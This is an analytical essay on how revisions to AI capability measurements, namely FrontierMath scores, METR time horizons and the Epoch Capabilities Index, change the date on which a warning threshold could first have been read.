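When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, its research chief, Mark Chen, said that o3 scored over 25% on FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing power for each answer. A month earlier, no model had scored above 2%. On 18 April 2025 (the date given in Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*), Epoch AI reported that the version OpenAI had just released scored 10% in its own test.

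*Nobody's Perfect* quotes Epoch AI's possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used better software around the model, let it compute for longer, or used a different set of problems (180, against Epoch AI's 290). The released model also had less computing power than the one OpenAI had tested.

The 25% score is what OpenAI could get from o3 in its own laboratory, and the 10% score is what Epoch AI could get from the public version. So the lower score, unlike a corrected answer key, doesn't show that the higher one was wrong. The 25% score is more relevant to concerns about what companies can do in private, and the 10% score to concerns about misuse by customers. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported a score of 25% for GPT-5 with its standard limit on computing, and 29% with ten times as much. The date for passing a 25% threshold therefore differs by up to ten months, depending on whether the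 threshold refers to what a company can get in its own laboratory or what others can get from a public version.

According to the same October analysis, a software bug had made Epoch AI run GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting instead of the high setting it intended. The correct score for the high setting was 27%.

The o3 gap was also unusual. Epoch AI compared companies' own scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with scores from its independent runs and found that most matched closely. An observer in 2024 who ignored every company-reported score would have learned of many accurate results later than necessary.

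### When a correction moves the readable date

The formula for real-time lead time uses the first vintage in which a value passes the threshold. A downward correction in a later vintage doesn't change the earlier one, so the readable date stays the same.

Suppose an observer had decided to treat any reported FrontierMath score of 20% or more as a warning. OpenAI's reported score triggered that warning in December 2024. Later replacing that score with Epoch AI's 10% would remove the warning from the table, much as revised GDP data removed Britain's double-dip recession. The lower figure may be a reason to count the warning as a false alarm, but the observer still received it. An observer who had decided beforehand to trust only Epoch AI's measurements would have received no warning that December.

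An upward correction can make a signal readable, but only from the day the correction is published. For example, a rerun on the second version of FrontierMath might show that a model from early 2026 had already scored above a 70% threshold. That would be good evidence of what the model could do when it was released, and anyone dating the ability's arrival should use it. But the signal still became readable no earlier than 12 June, unless the observer had some other way to see it.

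From 11 May, readers knew that about a third of the problems probably had fatal errors. A published score of 47% could then have meant about 70% on the sound problems, if models never matched the faulty answer keys. Someone who already had a rule for adjusting scores this way could have had the warning a month before the corrected figures appeared.

New evidence about what people could see can justify moving a readable date back. An email might show that a company shared a score with an observer months before publishing it, or an old copy of a web page might show that a table contained a different number from the one researchers had assumed. A copy of Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) from 17 April 2026, before the correction, still describes the original 350 problems. Such a copy is better evidence of what a reader saw in April than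 any rerun, however accurate.

For each model, researchers estimating lead time need to record both the score that observers had on a given date and the best current estimate of the true score. They can use the score observers had to date the warning, and the current estimate to help judge whether the warning was right and sometimes to date the event itself.

### Should good observers have known?

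One could object that this is too lenient on observers, because everyone knows benchmarks have errors and a competent observer should have adjusted for them without waiting for an official correction. If so, observers could have read the signals earlier than the published scores suggest, and they should have recognized some false alarms at the time.

Gema and colleagues cite two 2023 reports of errors in MMLU, and OpenAI explained in August 2024 why faulty tests made SWE-bench scores too low. A 95% threshold on MMLU set after June 2024 required a score that a perfect model might miss. Besiroglu and colleagues published an error rate with FrontierMath, so readers could have allowed for errors in about 5% of the problems from the first day.

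A general suspicion of benchmarks isn't enough to work out which way to adjust a score, or by how much. The best criticism of FrontierMath that has a known date and bears on o3 is *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a March 2025 post by a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist. He argued that people, himself included, had read too much into o3's score of 25%. The smaller o3-mini had scored 32% in OpenAI's tests, yet when he tried the public version, it did worse on competition problems than he had done in ninth grade. He advised taking high scores less seriously, but the errors that Epoch AI found in 2026 meant that scores on the benchmark had been too low.

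A benchmark score can understate how many of the benchmark's problems a model can solve and still overstate how good the model is at mathematics in general. An observer who discounted FrontierMath scores in 2025 because of this criticism would have moved further from the corrected scores, though perhaps closer to the models' actual mathematical ability.

The critic also wrote that the first of the public sample problems contained a formula that made no sense. He had noticed it in five minutes, though the problem had been online for four months. The problem's author agreed and fixed the formula, but thought that models had understood what he meant. Epoch AI had released five sample problems. If 5% of all problems were faulty and the samples were typical, the chance of at least one fault among the five would be $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%. If 42% were faulty, it would be 93%. Finding a fault was therefore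 about four times as likely under the higher error rate, which is a good reason to check more problems, but most people had no access to the others.

The scores also misled people well placed to judge them. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician and the main developer of FrontierMath, told the critic the day after the o3 announcement that he was shocked too, and that he expected o3 to "crush the IMO". Glazer later pointed out that the announcement had contained two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%, though he still did not know how OpenAI had achieved the higher one. A careful viewer could have noticed the lower score in December, so the April result was less surprising than the headlines made it seem.

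Outsiders also did not know that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged that the group had not been clear enough about this relationship. That access does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but a reader who knew about it would have had a specific reason for caution in December 2024. It would be unfair to expect the same caution from a reader who did not know.

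A fair test uses the error rate that was publicly available at the time. In October 2025, a cautious assumed error rate of 10% would have raised GPT-5's score from 29% to about 32% on sound problems. The rate published in June 2026 raises it to about 50%. An alarm set at 40% would go off only with the later rate, which was not public in October 2025.

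## METR's time horizons in successive versions, 2025 to 2026

When METR revised its time horizons in January 2026, it published the old and new estimates side by side. Readers can therefore compare versions of this indicator, as economists compare successive GDP estimates, and work out when a given warning was available.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled programmers to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An ordinary average would give slow attempts more weight and make the tasks about 25% longer. If METR has no human time for a task, a researcher estimates one. Each AI model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

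The next step is to fit a curve to these results. If a task takes a human $t$ minutes, the model's predicted chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Each model has its own fitted values of $h$ and $\beta$. At $t = h$ the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with $h = 120$ and $\beta = 1$ would succeed on 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks.

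The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it first put at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks METR includes.

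To show this uncertainty, METR repeats the fit many times on random selections of its tasks and attempts, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. The range has usually run from about half the estimate to about double it. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimate was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a range from under two hours to more than 20. One of the original study's main authors wrote for METR in January 2026 that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

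### Models from 2019, measured in 2025

METR published its first series on 19 March 2025, about six years after GPT-2's reference date and two years after that of the original GPT-4, from March 2023. GPT-2's horizon is so short that METR had to write 66 new tasks, many lasting only seconds, to measure models that weak.

Measuring old models this way makes it possible to compare GPT-2 and o3 on the same kind of test. The tests people used in 2019 would have given scores at the time, but nobody could have compared them with scores for models six years later.

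The long history also makes the trend look better tested than it was. METR fitted the seven-month doubling time to points it already had, so the trend's record as a forecast begins only in March 2025. Over the next nine months, the trend implied growth by a factor of about 2.4, but METR measured a factor of about six. METR had warned from the start, however, that growth might have sped up in 2024.

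Charts that reuse METR's results usually show when each model was released but not when METR published its estimate. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* plots the record horizon by release date and dates its latest observation to April 2026. METR's only estimate for a model announced that month was for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and METR published it on 8 May.

### Version 1.1

On 29 January 2026 METR replaced its original estimates, now called version 1.0, with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the total from 170 to 228. It also changed the description, the human time or both for 53 of the tasks it kept. Most of the removed or altered tasks had been confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of those 31.

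METR remeasured 14 of the 33 models in the old series. It left out the rest because companies had withdrawn them, because they needed too much new software, or because they had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. These are some of the changes, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
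| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

In version 1.0, GPT-4's time horizon appeared to rise by more than half between the March and November 2023 releases. In version 1.1, the two releases have nearly the same horizon. The March release crosses a five-minute alarm threshold in version 1.0, but neither release reaches it in version 1.1, so in this case the revision moves the crossing to a later date.

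A later analysis suggests why the GPT-4 estimates moved so much. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI the longer they take humans. He found that difficulty hardly changes between about two and 30 minutes. If a five-minute task is nearly as hard for a model as a 20-minute one, a few extra passes or failures can move the horizon a long way. Both GPT-4 releases had horizons in the two-to-30-minute range in both versions.

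METR had also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and it ran some models on both. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. On the new tasks, it was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. The change of software therefore seems to explain little of o3's rise. The 16-minute drop on the old tasks is still large given that neither the model nor the tasks had changed, and METR found that o3 did significantly better with Vivaria on those tasks.

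The doubling times changed as follows:

| Models included | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, but joined their old estimates to new ones for later models. The stability of the figure for the whole period is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Economists have a similar problem when they calculate growth from two columns of a vintage table, because part of the "growth" can come from a change in method.

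The comparison from 2023 avoids the join. METR describes the new rate as 20% more rapid, but the doubling time is about 20% shorter and the growth rate is about 26% higher. Extending each version's trend from its own estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, gives a horizon of 167 hours (about one month of work) in March 2028 under version 1.0 and in September 2027 under version 1.1.

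METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which would mean version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. The US government made a similar change when it decided to count software as investment, and an observer in 2025 could not have been expected to anticipate either change.

Readers can easily attribute the new doubling time to the original plot. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review story, gives the original plot's doubling time as four months. The original headline figure was seven months, and four months is close to the 131 days that METR published ten months later.

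### Which model first passed two hours?

Suppose an observer had decided in March 2025 to treat a time horizon of two hours as a warning. In version 1.0, the first model above that threshold is GPT-5, at 138 minutes, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. In version 1.1, it is o3, at 121 minutes, released on 16 April 2025. The revision makes the crossing 113 days earlier and lengthens the hindsight lead time for any later event by the same amount.

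Nobody could have known of that crossing in April 2025, because METR then estimated o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half. *tdko's shortform*, an online comment on GPT-5's result, still gives the estimate as 1 hour and 32 minutes. The 121-minute figure appeared on 29 January 2026, 288 days after o3's release. By then the observer already had the warning from GPT-5, so the readable date stays at 7 August 2025.

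The new crossing of the two-hour mark is also very uncertain. The new version's interval for o3 runs from 74 to 201 minutes. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that o3's true horizon exceeds two hours is about 51%, up from 22% in version 1.0. For GPT-5, the chance rises from 65% to about 95%.

An observer who wanted the whole interval above two hours would have waited much longer:

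| Rule for a warning | First model in version 1.0 | First model in version 1.1 | Readable date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate above two hours | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | o3 (16 April 2025) | 7 August 2025 |
| Whole 95% interval above two hours | None | Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 29 January 2026 |

GPT-5 misses the stricter test in version 1.1 by three minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 failed it in version 1.0 because its interval began at 110 minutes, even though its central estimate was almost five hours. With more long tasks in version 1.1, METR narrowed the interval enough for the model to pass. In this case, the revision gave the observer a warning that was unavailable from the older, less precise data.

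The two rules put the readable date almost six months apart, which is more than the revision moved the central crossing.

METR responds to worries about the revision by saying that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals. This is true of every model in the table above except the November 2023 GPT-4, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower limit of 4.0. This is a fair defence of the original study, but a lenient test, because the old intervals allow for a completely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks in version 1.1 were also in version 1.0. The estimates should therefore move less than the intervals allow.

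The intervals also span a wide range of dates. At a doubling time of 131 days, an estimate that is half or double the true value shifts the date of a crossing by 131 days. A revision can therefore stay well within the interval and still change a lead time by four months.

METR's author considered the long-run growth rate and its extrapolation the most important results, and the exact horizon of any one model much less important. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports that view. It reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons rose by 28 to 47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts. If METR's human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of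 2.3 in either direction.

But lead time also depends on the level. Changing the level by a factor of 2.3 moves every threshold crossing by about five months at the faster doubling time and by more than eight months at the original one.

### The error corrected in March 2026

The fitting program was meant to find the curve that made a model's passes and failures most likely. Until 3 March 2026, it also subtracted a penalty proportional to $\beta^2$, which made all the curves a little too flat. Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularization, to stop a fit from following noise, but METR explained that month that including it here was a mistake.

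The effect on the horizon depends on how strong the model is. Rearranging the formula for the curve gives

$$h = t\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Take a strong model that succeeds on 90% of attempts at one-hour tasks. With $\beta = 1$, its horizon is nine hours. With a flatter slope of $\beta = 0.9$, the curve takes longer to come down to 50%, and the horizon becomes 11.5 hours. For a weak model that succeeds on only 10% of such attempts, the same change shortens the horizon, from 6.7 minutes to 5.2. (In METR's program the fit adjusted both numbers at once, so the real errors were smaller.)

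Correcting the mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its figures from METR's data file in October 2026, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is now about 4.9 hours, down from 5.3. The lower bound of its interval is 2.7 hours, so it still passes the stricter two-hour test.

o3's position is less secure, because its estimate was only one minute above the two-hour threshold and a fall of 1% would put it below. The correction lowered the strongest models most, raised the weakest, and affected those in between less. A revised edition of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts o3 at around 110 minutes. Its abstract does not specify which version of the tasks or the fitting program produced that number, so it does not prove that the March correction pushed o3 under two hours. The lower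 figure is still a good reason not to base any conclusions on the 113 days.

If o3 no longer exceeds two hours, the next remeasured model that does is GPT-5, which would still be at 171 minutes after a 20% cut. The crossing would then return to August 2025, and the extra lead time would disappear, perhaps after appearing in METR's published data for only 33 days.

Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, is another candidate. Its horizon was 109 minutes in version 1.0, and METR did not remeasure it. A rise of a little over 10% would have taken it past two hours, and the estimates for o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, all released within three months of Grok 4, rose by more than that. The first model above two hours in today's data may therefore depend on which models METR had time to retest.

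The correction mattered more for the newest model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR had published an estimate for it on 20 February, so readers had an inflated figure for 11 days. On 5 March, Cotra compared her forecast with the corrected estimate of just under 12 hours.

That figure also depends on other choices that METR considers reasonable. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record is strictly better than the real one. This happened because occasional failures on very easy tasks force the curve to be shallow, and without them it can fall more steeply and reach 50% sooner. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done unusually well on a handful of public machine learning tasks. When METR asked Anthropic about those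 tasks, Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

An observer whose warning threshold was eight hours, roughly a working day, would have seen it crossed on the full set of tasks but not on the private tasks alone. *How to game the METR plot* had raised a similar concern about version 1.0. It found only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the models of the time, so one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon considerably.

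### How long readers waited for an estimate

METR's web page for time horizons has a log of when it added each model. Here are the delays for nine of them, counted from the companies' release dates:

| Model | Released | In METR's log | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | −1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
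| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |

The median delay is 25 days. At a doubling time of 131 days, the trend rises by about 14% in that time, and by about 50% in the 77 days before Gemini 3 Pro's estimate appeared. METR could publish GPT-5's estimate at once because it had tested the model before release, as its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes. The delay therefore depends on METR's access to a model as well as the time needed to test it.

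The log is a good source, but some of its dates are doubtful. It dates the GPT-5 entry one day before the model's public release, but METR's policy is to publish only after release, so the date is probably off by one day. It also dates the addition of DeepSeek-R1 to 6 March 2025, 13 days before METR published the time-horizon method. The log's page went live only on 6 February 2026, so METR must have compiled the 2025 entries afterwards or copied them from elsewhere. The original announcements are a better source for the exact date when a result could first be read.

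In early September 2026, METR still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate in this series. As of 6 October, the latest entry in the log was still from 8 May, 151 days earlier. At the recent rate, the horizon would have more than doubled in that time, but anyone relying on this page would have seen no change.

### Above 16 hours

The entry of 8 May 2026 also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the enlarged set nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the longest ones, it has few failures from which to estimate where its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends increasingly on the assumed shape of the curve. That is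 why the interval around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was so wide.

Version 1.1 therefore could not be used to tell whether a model had reached a 24-hour threshold, however capable the models became. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was also 24 hours, and nobody could properly score it with the tasks METR was using when she made it.

METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and some that require more judgement. In one of these tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The title of the update, by Kinniment and colleagues, describes the relevant abilities as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

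Longer tasks should make it possible to estimate when models passed 24 hours. If the first model to do so was released in the spring or summer of 2026, METR will plot it at its release date, as it did with GPT-2. Anyone reading the chart later could then think the warning was available months before METR had the tasks to detect it.

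## Dating the 2024 acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has reported several times that AI progress sped up in 2024, but it has changed its account of when and how. In December 2025 it dated the change to 8 April 2024. By September 2026 it was describing a separate, faster trend that began on 12 September 2024 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Both accounts were based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Hindsight lead times measured from the two dates would differ by five months. The index did not exist in 2024, so nobody could have read either date from it then.

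### One scale for models and benchmarks

A benchmark is informative only for a while, because it can't rank weak models that all score close to zero or strong ones that all score close to 100%. The ECI addresses this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) describes the method, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed together.

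Each model $m$ has one number, its capability $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. As capability increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow one.

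A program fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. Two models can be compared without a shared test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. The fit does not use release dates, so a bend in the index over time does not come from any assumption about how fast AI improves.

The index's units are arbitrary, with the scale set to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that only differences between models and relative changes in slope are meaningful, and that five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. Since GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, no score on the current scale can have been calculated before then.

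### Why old models get new values

The index estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, so a new score can change the values of models that nobody has retested. If a weak new model does surprisingly well on a benchmark, the benchmark's estimated difficulty falls, and the value of every model that had done well on it falls slightly too.

The two fixed points on the scale have a similar effect. If $C_S$ and $C_G$ are the raw capabilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, then

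$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20\,\frac{C_m - C_S}{C_G - C_S}$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 in Ho and colleagues' raw units, o3 scores 2.51 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, which puts o3 at 146.7 on the ECI. If new tests raised GPT-5's raw score to 2.70, its ECI score would still be 150 by definition, and o3's would drop to 145.7.

Epoch AI also changes what goes into the fit. Ho and colleagues used 38 benchmarks, while Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59. Epoch AI rescales scores on the original FrontierMath to allow for the errors found in 2026, so a correction to one benchmark can change scores throughout the index. It has also replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian model.

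Most of the resulting revisions are small, but even a small one can change the date on which a threshold was crossed. Suppose someone had chosen an ECI of 155 as a warning threshold. In a table that Epoch AI published in about May 2026, the first models above 155 are GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both released on 5 February 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, is at 154.2. By September, GPT-5.2 Pro had risen to 155.1, which moved the crossing date eight weeks earlier in hindsight, and Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen just below 155.

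### A bend on 8 April 2024

For its December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021, which gave it 149 models. It kept only the 17 that had the highest ECI of any model so far when they came out. To these it fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a breakpoint, the date at which the trend changes slope:

$$y = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\, t - \tau)$$

Here $y$ is the record ECI, $t$ is time and $\tau$ is the breakpoint. The slope is $b$ before the break and $b + c$ after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 values of $\tau$, found the best-fitting lines for each, and chose the value with the smallest sum of squared errors. That breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The record ECI grew by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after.

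A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more numbers to adjust. Epoch AI therefore compared the two with the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. If $n$ is the number of points, $k$ the number of parameters and $R$ the sum of squared errors, they are

$$\text{AIC} = n\ln(R/n) + 2k \qquad \text{BIC} = n\ln(R/n) + k\ln n$$

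The bent line had an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 for the straight line, and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4 (lower is better for both). Epoch AI converted the AIC difference into an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the bend. That ratio is probably too high for 17 data points, and the usual small-sample correction to the AIC reduces it to about four.

Epoch AI also repeated the analysis on random resamples of its data. The bent line scored better in about 90% of resamples on AIC and 80% on BIC. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes ran from 1.3 to 3.1, so some acceleration looked likely. The date was much less certain, with an interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The early date is three days after the release of GPT-4, and the late one is about three weeks before the first reasoning models.

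The analysis has a published erratum. Epoch AI originally fitted the two lines separately, then shifted the second vertically until they met. A reader suggested fitting both at once, which gives a better overall fit. This changed the slopes by about 0.1 points a year and moved the breakpoint from 9 April to 8 April. The one-day change makes no practical difference because the estimate has a 17-month interval, but the erratum is a good example of how to record a revision, since it gives the old value, the new value and the reason.

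### Testing the bend on later models

A curve that fits past data well may still predict badly, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (16 April 2026) tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early part of each series, measured the error on models released later, then added one more model to the early part and repeated the process. Its main measure was the error over the next six months.

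The analysis compared how well different curves predicted the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML. On the first three measures, the best predictions came from two unconnected straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so the precise growth rate is uncertain. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, with no sign of acceleration.

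This is a truncated-data test, because the values for earlier models come from the 2026 index. It also relies on the category of reasoning models, which a forecaster would not have had when the first ECI training window ended in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released a reasoning model. Nobody could have known then that the series would need a second line.

The label is also less clear-cut than it sounds. Epoch AI points out that around the time companies began releasing reasoning models, they also began using more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Any of these changes could have caused the acceleration.

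### Two lines in place of one bend

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the two-line account with index values from 1 September. The record among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, and the record among non-reasoning models by 6.

Epoch AI assigned the labels afterwards. It classed every model up to and including GPT-4.5, released on 27 February 2025, as non-reasoning, except seven named models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. It classed all later models as reasoning. This rule is sensible for sorting a finished table, but someone in early 2025 could not have known that GPT-4.5 would be the last model on the slower line.

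The two accounts are closer than their dates suggest. On 12 September 2024 the reasoning line starts at 137.3, about 4.7 points above the other line, which equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The December method could not represent a jump because it forced its two lines to meet. If extended, the September lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out. A sudden jump in September could therefore look like a gradual bend some months earlier. The December interval did not allow for this, since every resample used the same kind of bent line.

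The data had changed too. These are some of the values in the two published tables:

| Model | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.3 | 128.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 (24 May 2024) | 127.2 (14 May 2024) and 132.7 (24 September 2024) |
| o1-mini | 136.4 | 136.6 |
| o3-pro | 148.8 | 147.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |

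The largest change that affects the trend is to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google released more than one version of this model, but the December table has a single entry, with a high score and a date in May. The September table has separate entries, and the high score belongs to the later version. The December entry probably combined the later version's results with the earlier version's date. Epoch AI now merges results only for models with the same name and release date.

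The correction moves a frontier point by four months. In December's data, Gemini 1.5 Pro set a record in May 2024 that stood until o1-mini came out in September. In the newer data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet holds the record over the summer with a score of 130. The September version of Gemini sets a record only among non-reasoning models, because o1-mini had come out 12 days earlier with a higher score.

Replacing the Gemini point in the December data with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and changing nothing else, moves the best breakpoint by about five weeks, to mid-May 2024. It does not produce a break in September, and it slightly increases the bent line's advantage over the straight one, so this one row does not appear to explain why Epoch AI's account changed. Allowing a jump between the lines was a separate decision.

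(Other dates changed as well. The spring 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro moved from 9 April to 31 March. A reference date is itself a piece of data that somebody has to look up, and it can be wrong.)

### When could anyone have seen it?

A paper that Ho and colleagues submitted on 28 November 2025 reported a breakpoint in April 2024, after which capabilities grew 1.95 times as fast. Someone relying on this index could therefore see the acceleration only almost 20 months after its estimated start. METR had offered an earlier hint in March 2025, when it suggested that growth in time horizons might have sped up in 2024.

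Part of the 20-month delay was unavoidable, because detecting a change of slope takes several later data points. A truncated-data test can help estimate how large that part was. The simplest version cuts off December's list of 17 record models at successive dates.

With the records up to the end of 2024, the best single break is a slowdown in early 2022, because the first four records rise by almost 15 points in just over three months. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025 makes an acceleration the best break, but a straight line still has the lower AIC. With o3 added a week later, the bent line is slightly better on both criteria, and its breakpoint is already in late April 2024. By this test, the bend became detectable about a year after it occurred, and another seven months or so passed before anyone published it.

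A better test would recalculate the index at each date. Epoch AI's *Overview* links to public code for the ECI, so a researcher could remove every model and benchmark that came out after, say, June 2024, fit the index to the rest and look for a bend. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 22 came out after 8 April 2024. Someone building the index that day would have had at most 17, many of them old tests such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande on which the best models already scored highly. This experiment could show whether 17 tests would have separated the leading models well enough to reveal a change.

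It still could not recover what people saw at the time. A benchmark's release date doesn't show when somebody published a particular model's score on it, and today's files may contain scores from tests run a year after the model came out. The public code also doesn't show when Epoch AI first gave Gemini 1.5 Pro two entries, or what value a visitor to its website saw for o3 in November 2025, so only saved copies of the tables can establish these facts.

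### How soon could the index detect the next acceleration?

Ho and colleagues were less interested in dating the past than in catching a future acceleration, such as one caused by AI automating its own development. They tested this on invented data, where they knew the true date of the change. In a typical run they did the following:

1. They generated 600 models spread evenly over ten years, with capabilities that rose steadily until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast.
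2. They generated 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily throughout.
3. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, with some random error in the underlying capabilities and difficulties, and dropped scores below 5% or above 95%.
4. They fitted the index to these scores, searched for a breakpoint, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope was more than a set multiple of the first.

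With moderate noise and every model accelerating, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which roughly quadrupled when noise rose from half the baseline to four times the baseline. Detection was also slower when only some of the models accelerated (25% according to the paper's main text, 10% according to its appendix). Larger accelerations were hardly any quicker to detect.

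But when the invented data contained no acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If a real acceleration were under way in one out of ten periods checked, and the method never missed one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend it only for flagging cases that need more investigation. In a summary for general readers, Epoch AI called the method a possible "early warning signal" and gave the two-to-three-month figure but not the false-alarm rate.

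The simulated data are also easier to analyze than the real data. At the paper's example noise level, simulated models typically score within a point or two of the trend on the ECI scale. Real releases include many small models that score tens of points below the record and provide little information about how fast it is rising. Only 11 models set a record between April 2024 and November 2025. The simulation also omits the delay between a model's release and its test scores.

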